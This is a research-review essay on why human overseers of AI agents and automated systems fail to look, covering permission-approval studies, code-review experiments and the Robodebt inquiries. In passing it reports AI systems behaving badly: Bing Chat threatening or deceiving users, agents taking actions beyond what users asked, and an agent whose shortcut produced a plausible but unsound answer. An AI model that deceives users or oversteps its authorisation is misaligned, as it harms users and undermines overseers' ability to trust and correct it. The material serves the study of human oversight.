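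The table made no difference to honesty. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (maximal cheating), people chose 4.28 on average with the table and 4.09 without it. People did use the table. Those who had it tried between seven and eight settings on average, compared with about three for the others, and predicted the machine's reports more accurately. The moral labels, by contrast, lowered the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people who chose complete honesty rose from 11 to 30 percent, and the share who chose maximal cheating fell from 31 to 20 percent.

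These participants could therefore excuse themselves even if they understood how the machine worked. They could know exactly what it would report and still think of themselves as maximizing profit. Similarly, a log that accurately lists which documents a system used might affect an overseer less than a plain statement that the system refused a claim without reading the doctor's letter.

However, the participants could not avoid the moral labels, which were printed on the dial. Chan's loan officers could avoid the explanation, and they did so more often when they expected it to concern race and gender. Moral language may improve decisions when everyone has to read it, but discourage people from looking when they can avoid it. If a hospital renamed its test report "Patients this system could harm", the report might become more effective among approvers who read it but, as the self-image model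 implies, some might choose not to read it because of the new title.

### Handing a moral choice to an AI

Some people would rather avoid a difficult decision, even if they gain nothing by avoiding it. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between two real donations, one providing a mosquito net for one child and the other providing vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could also hand the choice to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group, but they knew that they would then never learn which donation had been made.

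In an experiment with 800 people, most of them students, 17 percent handed the choice to the AI and 6.75 percent handed it to a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the rates were 27.8 and 18.3 percent. People who handed over the choice felt less responsible for it, especially if they gave it to the AI. Because no one who delegated learned the outcome, the experiment can't show whether not knowing was part of the appeal.

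The reasons people gave don't clearly show that they wanted to escape responsibility. Among students who delegated to the AI, 44 percent wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19 percent mentioned handing over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4 and 44 percent. But Hüholt and Szech found signs that people believed in the AI's ability partly because it was convenient to. When people could delegate to the AI, they rated its ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When they could delegate only to a person, the rating was 2.47 either way.

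The difference is small, and people facing a real decision may just have thought harder about whether the AI could help. If Hüholt and Szech are right, though, an overseer who says she left the log closed because she trusted the system may be telling the truth, but part of her trust may come from not wanting to deal with what the log contains. Researchers who measure trust and treat it as an alternative to willful ignorance could then underestimate how much willful ignorance there is.

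People may also use an AI to make selfishness easier. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and someone who had no say. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT took much longer, but around 35 percent chose to do so, and they gave away significantly less money. A comparison group followed the same procedure with an ordinary computer program instead of ChatGPT.

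Generous people, who would normally have given more, were more likely to choose to involve the AI, so an existing difference in character would not easily explain the smaller gifts. This also fits the idea that people with some conscience have the most use for an excuse. Tontrup and Sprigman found that people who assigned more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it.

An overseer can get a similar benefit by doing nothing. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Krügel and colleagues in which people did not correct a machine's decision when it benefited them. They also cite Dong and Bocian, who found that people assign more responsibility to an AI for their own misdeeds than for other people's. An overseer may therefore overestimate how much of the blame observers like those in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues would give the AI.

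### Overseers with fewer options

Overseers may also feel less responsible because the system leaves them little to decide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights, each of which ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI support system left all six actions available or reduced them to four, two or one, removing only actions it classed as unsafe. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt for it.

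People with a single available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. On the first nine flights, people made better decisions only when the system had left them a single action. Reducing the options to two preserved the feeling of responsibility but did not measurably improve safety.

No participant could have prevented the last crash, however many actions they could choose from. People with several options felt more responsible because they seemed to have had a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering overseers choices that make no real difference. They also found that participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, so an overseer whose only alternative to approval is to do nothing may rarely choose it.

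The experiment doesn't show whether people who feel less responsible look less, because participants had to watch each flight and had no further information to seek or avoid. Feeling less responsible could make people look less or more. A reviewer who can only click "approve" has little reason to open the log, but she also has less to fear from it, because nobody can expect her to act on what she finds. If she could reject a claim, looking would be more useful, but she would also gain more from being able to say she didn't know.

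### Professionals, repeated decisions and safety faults

The loan officers and drone monitors were ordinary people recruited online, but a study of more than 1,200 managers comes closer to real oversight. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. Some were told that the documents came from an AI tool, some that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and some that they came from a human employee called Alex. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that when the AI was presented as an employee, managers found 18 percent fewer errors and assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals.

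This suggests that experienced people also look less carefully when they can see someone or something else as responsible. But the managers had no reason to fear finding an error, and they may have checked less because they trusted an "employee" more than a tool. A professional loan officer might be more willing than Chan's participants to read an explanation, because her training and the law require attention to discrimination. She might also be less willing, because she could lose her career, while they could lose only a dollar.

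Making many decisions with the same system could matter even more. Chan's participants dealt with a small number of loans, so each explanation had little bearing beyond the decision at hand. A loan officer who learns from one explanation that the system penalizes women knows this about every later loan and about the loans she has already approved. She therefore has much more to lose from her first look, and may be more tempted to avoid it. An experiment with only a few decisions can't measure this effect.

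It is also unclear whether people would avoid evidence of a safety fault as they avoided evidence of unfair lending. The experiment described earlier, in which approvers could inspect safety evidence, tested AI models, not people. Discrimination is unusual because it need not reduce the decider's pay. A loan officer who earns a bonus when loans are repaid can still earn it with a biased system, as long as the system predicts defaults correctly, so the explanation can trouble her conscience but can't help her earn more. If a hospital paid approvers according to how well patients did, a hidden fault would threaten their bonus, so they would have a selfish reason to look for it. If it paid them for launching systems on time, finding a fault could cost them the bonus, which would put them in a position much closer to that of Chan's loan officers.

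## Measurements of whether reviewers and monitors look

Many programmers now oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and changing files. The programmers' software can record what they open, test and approve. Researchers can use these records to measure how often programmers look at an agent's work, but it is much harder to learn from them why programmers don't look.

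### Programmers checking an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew some Python six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could inspect it, test it, change it or ask the agent about it. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a fault that those tests did not catch in two. Participants knew from the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. Smart glasses tracked their gaze, and the software logged their typing, questions to the agent and the tests they ran.

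Participants corrected 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent faults with usable results. They were usually unaware that they had missed the others. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the supplied tests, so at most six of the 43 failures came from people who did no more than that. But in 23 cases the extra check was very general, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the fault, but in five of these they did not realize what it meant.

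After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the second round they corrected 51 percent of the silent faults, up from 28 percent in the first. They were no more likely to go beyond the supplied tests, but their checks were better targeted. Skill also seemed to matter, though the groups were small. The six beginners corrected 17 percent of the silent faults, and the seven advanced programmers corrected 57 percent.

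The gaze data did not reliably predict whether a participant would find a fault. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they found the silent fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into repairs. When they found the fault, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how much they typed and clicked might therefore misjudge which ones were careful.

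None of these measurements could reveal willful ignorance, because participants did not lose a bonus by finding a fault and no customer would suffer if they missed one. Finding a fault only meant a little more work. Still, the results show that a missed fault is poor evidence that an overseer didn't look, and even poorer evidence that she didn't want to know.

### Overseers who knew they were not checking

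Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without examining it carefully. Some knew at the time that they were doing this, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a problem of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, including one who realized when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another said they might not notice at all when they were really busy.

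Someone who knowingly skips a check is deliberately ignorant, but may not be avoiding the consequences of knowing. Users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake, when the task bored them or when the AI had been doing well. Fear of what they might find was not among the reported reasons.

Professional developers also skip much of the checking they could do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from a single large technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their checking afterwards, and they took shortcuts:

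- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summaries for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when it worked in areas they did not know well, which is where they were least able to catch its mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so they lost little by not watching. They also checked more closely when they would have to answer for the result. One read every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would expect an explanation in meetings. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This suggests that accountability encourages developers to look, but prototypes also do less damage when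 they fail, and the interviews can't separate the two reasons.

Interviews can reveal a motive only if people recognize it and are willing to admit it. A developer who was afraid of finding a fault the day before a launch could truthfully say that the tests had passed.

### Wrong methods that give the right answer

Even overseers who want to find faults can miss them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. The laboratory was testing how well agents do ordinary research, so its scientists had good reason to look for mistakes. In one task, an agent was asked to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer was within the permitted margin of error. The team discovered only when they went through the agent's steps that it had used one fly to represent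 the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed.

The lead researcher also described an error that can occur when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one. Every label then shifts by one frame of video. The code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible, but the labels no longer match what the fly was doing.

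Fieldwork like this can show whether overseers had a fair chance of finding a fault, which anyone should know before accusing them of evasion. It could also provide evidence of motive if the researchers watched people who had something to lose from a finding, but the scientists in this laboratory had nothing to lose from one.

### How often users approve an agent's requests

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and a user who answers acts as a reviewer. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93 percent.

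A high approval rate does not by itself show that people aren't reading. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI uses to examine similar requests. In the paper's example, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The AI reviewer examined all 720 and rejected seven, an approval rate of 99 percent. A careful reviewer will approve nearly all requests when nearly all of them are harmless.

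A request that people ought to refuse is a more informative test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The testers knew that Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

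People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who ruled on each action separately let through 96 of 238 such actions, or 40 percent. They had only 18 requests to consider, and more than a third deserved refusal. The actions also concerned everyday matters such as email and purchases, which are easier to judge than programming commands.

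People's accounts of their own reviewing are more favorable than the results of Anthropic's test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them, and 21 percent said they approved by default. Anthropic tested different people, so comparing the two sets of figures can't show how much anyone exaggerated.

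Many users stop permission requests from appearing. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports earlier Anthropic figures, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them had evidently switched from approving every step to intervening when something seemed wrong.

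Someone who turns on automatic approval consciously chooses not to see the requests, whereas someone who clicks "approve" may not have read them. But the choice is weak evidence of willful ignorance. Few players of the wiggle room game stayed ignorant when they had to ask not to be informed, yet so many users turn off the requests that most of them probably just want to save time.

Users of coding agents also have less reason than many overseers to avoid bad news. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user both benefits from its work and oversees it. A programmer would usually want to know that a command was about to delete her files. The reviewer at the insurer is in a different position, because the patient suffers the harm from what she misses.

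### Fatigue, volume, trust and rare faults

People who have to approve too many requests may stop paying attention to them, which is known as approval fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the share of testers who rejected the dangerous command fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Rejecting it presumably had much the same consequences throughout, so fatigue explains the fall more naturally than a growing wish not to know. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

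Fatigue can also lead people to give up reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the requests did not make clear what a command would do to the files. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model to show that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make oversight less safe, because each harmless request uses up attention needed for dangerous ones. The model is plausible, but its results come from calculations rather than observations of people.

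Sometimes there is too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested one that highlighted relevant text and images and linked them to the task's requirements. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the display improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

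Repeated success also makes people check less, and Passi and Singh warn that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones for this reason. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that trust may return quickly after a failure. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent faults when the previous task had contained a visible fault, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two faults. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

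Finally, people tend to miss things that rarely appear, even when they are trying to find them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same tendency in trained radiologists and airport screeners. One explanation is that people's minds wander, according to the title of a study by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

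This may help explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones. It also adds to the problem in the payment model, where a reviewer has little reason to make an effort when errors are rare. In the search experiments, people missed the target even though the image was in front of them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports in its title that people do better when finding the target pays. A bonus can therefore change how many faults people find even if nobody is trying to stay ignorant.

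### A comparison that could reveal a motive

The earlier test for motive, in which the insurer divides its reviewers into two groups, could also compare each overseer with herself. A company would record how often she looks when a finding would make her lose a bonus or miss a deadline, and how often she looks when it would not. Suppose programmers review an agent's changes to software that hospitals use. They see a short summary of each change and can click to open the full test record. The company randomly divides the changes into two groups and tells the reviewer which group each change is in. If she finds a serious fault in a change from either group, the release stops, but she loses her bonus for that change only if it is in the first group.

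The workload must be equal in both groups, so the records should be equally long and contain faults equally often, and someone other than the reviewer should make all the repairs. The reviewer should not earn anything extra for finding a fault, because that could make her more attentive in one group.

Deadlines are hard to study because people who are short of time have an innocent reason to look less. One developer told Salerno and colleagues in an interview about reading none of the agent's code with three hours left to deliver it. A company studying deadlines should therefore give reviewers the same amount of time for every change and vary only what happens when they find a fault. A reviewer who found a fault would get an extension for half of the changes and miss the deadline for the other half.

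Suppose a reviewer opens 60 of every 100 records when her bonus is safe and 45 when it is at risk. She is probably leaving about 15 unopened to protect her bonus. She leaves the other 40 unopened even when her bonus is safe, so they need a different explanation, such as fatigue or trust. The company should count the records she opens separately from the faults she finds, because the rare-target effect makes people miss faults even in records they have opened. It should also measure how long she spends on each record, in case she opens some only for show.

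A further check could follow Chan's loan experiment, in which the bonus had almost no effect when the explanation could no longer reveal discrimination. The company could include changes that cannot contain a serious fault, such as spelling corrections. If reviewers still opened fewer records for these changes when their bonus was nominally at risk, they would be reacting to something other than the prospect of bad news.

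Anthropic's test could serve this purpose with a few changes. Testers would have to click to see the full command, and the command would have to threaten someone else, for example by deleting a customer's data. Half of the testers would lose a completion bonus if they reported a dangerous command, and the other half would keep the bonus either way. If about half of all testers clicked, a study with 1,053 people would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between the groups as large as the 8.8 points that Chan found. But paid testers would not be risking their careers, so a smaller difference among them would not rule out a larger one among professional overseers.

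The best place to run the comparison is therefore inside a company that employs overseers, but such a company may not want to know the results. If it learned that its bonuses discouraged reviewers from opening test records, it would have to change the bonuses or risk having the results used against it in court.

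## Organizations that did not look at their automated systems

A company can decline to study its own overseers, but after a public failure an official inquiry can make people hand over their emails and testify. The resulting records can show who had which document, when, and what they did next. One of the fullest such records covers Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Robodebt used simple automation, not AI, and its central calculation was a division by 26. But the ministers who approved it and the officials who ran it had much the same jobs as the people who approve and monitor AI deployments.

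Australia's Department of Human Services based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. Its Robodebt scheme took the person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to show that the original report was right or repay the difference. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her average was $1,000, so she appeared to have concealed $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. According to SBS, the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people. The government ended the practice after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

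Two inquiries have examined how this happened. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the whole affair and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. All investigations arising from the Royal Commission have now ended, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. The two inquiries used many of the same documents but often disagreed about people's motives.

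### A warning that disappeared from the proposal

By the end of 2014, two departments held evidence against averaging. Human Services had compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). This was a clear reason to investigate, although the figure doesn't show how large the differences were. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had internal legal advice that averaged debts might be inconsistent with the legislation. The legal magazine LSJ reports that there is no evidence this advice reached Human Services at the time.

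Social Services passed on its objections in January 2015. In February its minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document stating that the department thought the law would have to change. Five weeks later, a Cabinet committee approved a version of the proposal that didn't mention averaging. That version stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed" and that no new legislation was needed.

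Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had helped write the new version. The anti-corruption commission found that he knew averaging would be central to the scheme but told Social Services officials that the department would not use it. This was deception, not willful ignorance, because he already knew. But some of the people who received the new version had also seen the earlier warning, and they could have asked what had changed.

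The Royal Commission accepted that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not know Human Services would go ahead with averaging. But it concluded that she had avoided enquiring too closely, because Human Services was resisting her department's advice and the minister wanted the proposal. The promised savings depended on averaging, so she had good reason to ask how the scheme could achieve them without it. The anti-corruption commission found that Human Services had persuaded her with assurances that it would not use averaging, but still criticized her for failing to make sure her staff were satisfied the scheme was lawful. By 2017 she knew about the averaging, and the commission found that she then intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments.

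The inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask an obvious question about the missing legal warning. The anti-corruption commission cleared him. It found that he was handling 51 budget proposals from his portfolio during six weeks of meetings, and that he relied on officials to tell him whether each one needed legislation. It also argued that he would have spoken up if he had suspected anything, since the deception would probably have come out and damaged him. This argument is less convincing, because an approver who doesn't ask may expect to be able to say later that nobody told him. The workload is a better explanation, since a busy minister could easily miss a discrepancy between two documents he saw five weeks apart.

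The government stood to save about A$1 billion by approving the scheme, while welfare recipients bore the risk of error. But the savings don't establish a motive, since the government would have wanted them whether or not anyone suspected a legal problem.

### The legal review that nobody ordered

In early January 2017, while newspapers were reporting complaints about wrong debts, Barry Jackson, the acting head of Human Services, asked for advice on the legal basis for averaging. The scheme had been running for 18 months, and the department had never obtained advice on whether this use of averaging was lawful.

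The department's lawyers began drafting instructions for the Australian Government Solicitor, which could have given an outside opinion. But within a week they had written a note that defended averaging more confidently than their earlier drafts and no longer recommended outside advice. Lisa Carmody, one of the lawyers, testified that they could not seek an outside opinion unless the part of the department that ran the scheme wanted one, which left the decision to the people with the most to lose from an unfavourable answer.

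Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary, was in charge of the scheme. On Saturday, January 21, after reading about a possible class action, she emailed the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino. Golightly wasn't sure they needed formal outside advice yet, but wanted to be "ready with something but not scare the horses." Musolino replied that evening that no existing advice covered the whole process and that they could consider getting some.

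On Monday, Musolino recommended a full legal review in an email to another deputy secretary, Jonathan Hutson. Her list of questions included "Is it lawful to 'average' absent any other income information?" She didn't send the email to Golightly, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission inferred that she was worried about giving Golightly unwelcome advice. The review never took place. The commission concluded that Golightly had decided against it, though neither Musolino nor Hutson could remember a meeting about the review. Golightly died before the Royal Commission began, so neither inquiry could ask her.

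Musolino thought that Golightly was worried about the minister, whom she had assured that the scheme was lawful. If the minister learned that the department had commissioned a legal review, he might doubt those assurances. On this account, the request would have embarrassed Golightly whatever the lawyers concluded. But the Royal Commission saw no sensible reason for Golightly to avoid outside advice if she wanted a definitive answer, and thought that she wanted the department's own lawyers to confirm that averaging was lawful.

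Both motives may have played a part. Someone certain of a favorable answer would have had less to fear from asking, so Golightly's reluctance suggests some doubt, but it doesn't show that she thought the scheme was probably unlawful, which is roughly what the American test for willful blindness would require. In the same email she wrote that they were not concerned.

There is also a strong innocent explanation. Human Services had used averaging for years, although less often and usually with other evidence, and many of its officials believed that nothing important had changed. By then, Social Services was maintaining that the scheme was lawful. The lawyers were dealing with the Ombudsman, the Senate, journalists and ministers all at once, and Musolino remembered working "around the clock." Hutson testified that the review should have been a priority but had probably been lost among other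 work.

Musolino told the anti-corruption commission that she would have pressed harder if she had "genuinely believed we had a real problem," but that she did not know at that stage whether there was one. The department would have found out through the review. Someone who waits for proof of a problem before insisting on an investigation may never get it, even if she has no wish to stay ignorant. Musolino also said that she wouldn't have been brave enough to confront Golightly directly, so fear of a colleague probably also played a part.

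The Royal Commission inferred that she had kept quiet about the weakness of the legal arguments because she knew that senior officials did not want to hear about it. The anti-corruption commission rejected this, partly because in June 2018 she recommended inviting the Ombudsman to review the scheme again and confirm that it was legal. A person who expected bad news would be unlikely to invite an investigator, so this is good evidence that by June 2018 she believed the scheme was lawful, but weaker evidence of what she believed in January 2017.

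Her confidence in 2018 rested partly on the Ombudsman's first investigation. In April 2017, the acting Ombudsman had accepted that the scheme complied with the law, against the recommendation of his own team. According to the Royal Commission, the two departments had also acted to deceive his office. Human Services could then cite his conclusion as a reason not to look further. An overseer who relies on someone else's check may therefore be sincere but have very little evidence.

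The inquiries also disagreed about Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. The Royal Commission found that, after returning from leave, she had stopped the work on Jackson's request for advice because she feared what the Ombudsman might learn. The anti-corruption commission found that the lawyers had kept working for three days after her return and that none of the witnesses it questioned about this had been told to stop. It also found an email from January 20 in which she wrote that the department had to make sure the scheme was "in accordance with the law." The Ombudsman's investigation had taken over the lawyers' time, which explained the timing that had looked suspicious in 2023.

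### Findings that never became official

Officials can also look, find something unwelcome and then stop the finding from reaching the people who should act on it. In May and June 2015, Human Services tested the scheme on 2,600 people. About 60 percent did not respond, far more than the department had assumed. This mattered because the scheme would use averages for people who didn't supply better information. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell, but an email in November recorded that it was "not progressing to the Secretary."

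The Royal Commission considered two explanations, both consistent with the missing brief. Campbell may have heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff may have been afraid to give her bad news. In the second case, she would not have known the results, though she might have been partly responsible for her staff's fear.

In February 2017, Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to examine the scheme's problems. The contract required a final report, and PwC showed an official a nearly complete draft in May. PwC never delivered the final version, but the department paid in full. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had decided not to receive it because its criticisms would damage the department's reputation and hers. The anti-corruption commission thought it more likely that Golightly had made the decision without Campbell.

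The minister had already seen PwC's findings in a slide presentation. The department could protect the slides as Cabinet documents, but journalists might have obtained the report through a leak or a freedom of information request. Jason McNamara, the official who managed PwC's work, testified that leaks were a genuine concern, though he couldn't recall any discussion about refusing the report. He also thought the report was no more critical than the slides, while the Royal Commission considered it far more critical. If McNamara was right, the department's leaders already knew what PwC had found and were making it harder for anyone outside the government to find out. The innocent explanation, that they saw no need for a long report after the presentation, fits poorly with their having paid for one.

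Social Services dealt with unwelcome legal advice in a similar way. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the department a draft opinion that raised serious doubts about averaging, and the department never asked the firm to finalize it. Anne Pulford, one of the department's principal lawyers, told the Royal Commission that if outside advice stayed in draft, officials acted as if they had never received it. She had seen this many times, according to SBS. Another official wrote to a colleague that she was "extremely concerned" the department was sitting on the advice, and she predicted the matter would end up in court, the Canberra Times reports.

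Legal advice can stay in draft for good reasons. The lawyers may need more facts, or the department may have dropped the plan they were advising on. But an unfinished draft is also convenient for officials who want to learn what a lawyer thinks without having to act on it. They can ask for a final version if the draft is favorable and leave it alone otherwise. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the two departments finalize draft advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

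### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Readers of these documents now know that Robodebt was unlawful, which makes each missed warning look more obvious than it may have been. The anti-corruption commission noted that the legal arguments for averaging did not look hopeless to officials in January 2017. In 2018 Musolino told Renee Leon, who had succeeded Campbell as head of Human Services, that decision makers could rely on the best evidence available to them. No such legal principle existed, but Leon didn't notice the mistake either, though she had been a government lawyer for many years.

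Hindsight can affect witnesses too. Anna Fredericks, a former lawyer at Social Services, testified that she had no doubt independent lawyers would have found the scheme unlawful if they had known all about it, but she said this after the government had abandoned the scheme. Her testimony that an independent opinion would have caused "reputational damage" is more useful evidence of motive, because it concerns what officials stood to lose at the time.

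Investigating only unlawful programs creates another problem. Suppose that 100 government programs are unlawful and 900 are lawful, and that officials leave legal advice in draft in 30 percent of each group. An inquiry into the unlawful programs would find 30 abandoned drafts, each of which might look like part of a cover-up. Nobody would have investigated the 270 drafts abandoned at the same rate in lawful programs, where officials had nothing to hide. This is a real concern because Pulford testified that she had seen the practice many times. A better test would compare how often departments leave favorable and unfavorable drafts unfinished. If they abandoned the unfavorable ones much more often, effort and workload would be poor explanations.

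Willful ignorance may also have been more common than the record suggests. Golightly's remark about the horses survives because she put it in an email. An official who never raised the question, or raised it only in conversation, would have left no record for an inquiry to find.

In a 2021 judgment on the Robodebt class action, Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but found little to indicate that ministers and officials actually knew it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. This is a sensible starting point, but the later inquiries show that one failure can involve both. Withnell and Wilson deliberately misled people, others were overworked or trusted the wrong assurance, and Golightly probably preferred not to ask a question she could have had answered.

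### Written records of danger at AI companies

Human Services seems to have worried that the public would read PwC's report. Companies similarly worry about records that could help people sue them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing. They quote a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw, in which an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design fault. According to the guide, the email may later implicate the company in a lawsuit.

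The engineer could follow this advice, which protects the company in court, and still tell the supervisor in person. But a deployment approver in another office could not find the warning in the file, and neither could an engineer who joined the company a year later. Either might read the whole file and approve the design in good faith.

Lawyers can have a legitimate reason for such advice, because engineers sometimes exaggerate in hurried emails and a jury may mistake a guess for an established fact. A company can deal with this by asking engineers to describe risks accurately and record how it resolved them, rather than asking them not to write anything down. The guide is good evidence that companies have an incentive to avoid written warnings, but it addresses companies in general and doesn't show how many AI developers have avoided them.

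Casper and colleagues argue that legal requirements could reverse the incentive. If developers had to document their risk assessments, and courts and the public could examine them, a company with thin records would look worse than its competitors.

In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing that sometimes threatened users or tried to deceive them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organizational decisions behind them. The company presumably had much of the evidence and avoided further embarrassment by not publishing it, while other developers lost a chance to learn from its mistakes. Microsoft may have had innocent reasons, since companies seldom publish detailed accounts of their failures and this one might have revealed trade secrets. Its silence doesn't show that it refused to look, because it may well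 have investigated thoroughly without disclosing the results.

A broader comparison has the same limitation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclosed about their main models and how they built them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed many criteria and added new companies, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but most companies scored in both years also did worse. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

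According to the index, companies tended to disclose evaluations of both capabilities and risks, but these evaluations were often hard for outsiders to check. Companies gave limited detail about their methods, and only some let outside evaluators test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. If the questions in a safety test were also in a model's training data, a good result may reveal little about how the model will behave elsewhere.

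The companies disclosed especially little about how people used their models after release and what effects this had. A monitor would need this information, but it is also where the index is least useful for telling ignorance from secrecy, since a company that never studied its model's effects and one that kept its findings private would both score badly. Scores varied widely, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure depends mainly on how much priority a company gives it. Legal risk may still discourage disclosure, but it evidently doesn't prevent a company from being open.

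Some developers have reported finding a danger and acting on it. Wan and colleagues note that several companies said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before they could release their models. These companies had evidently looked for the danger before release.

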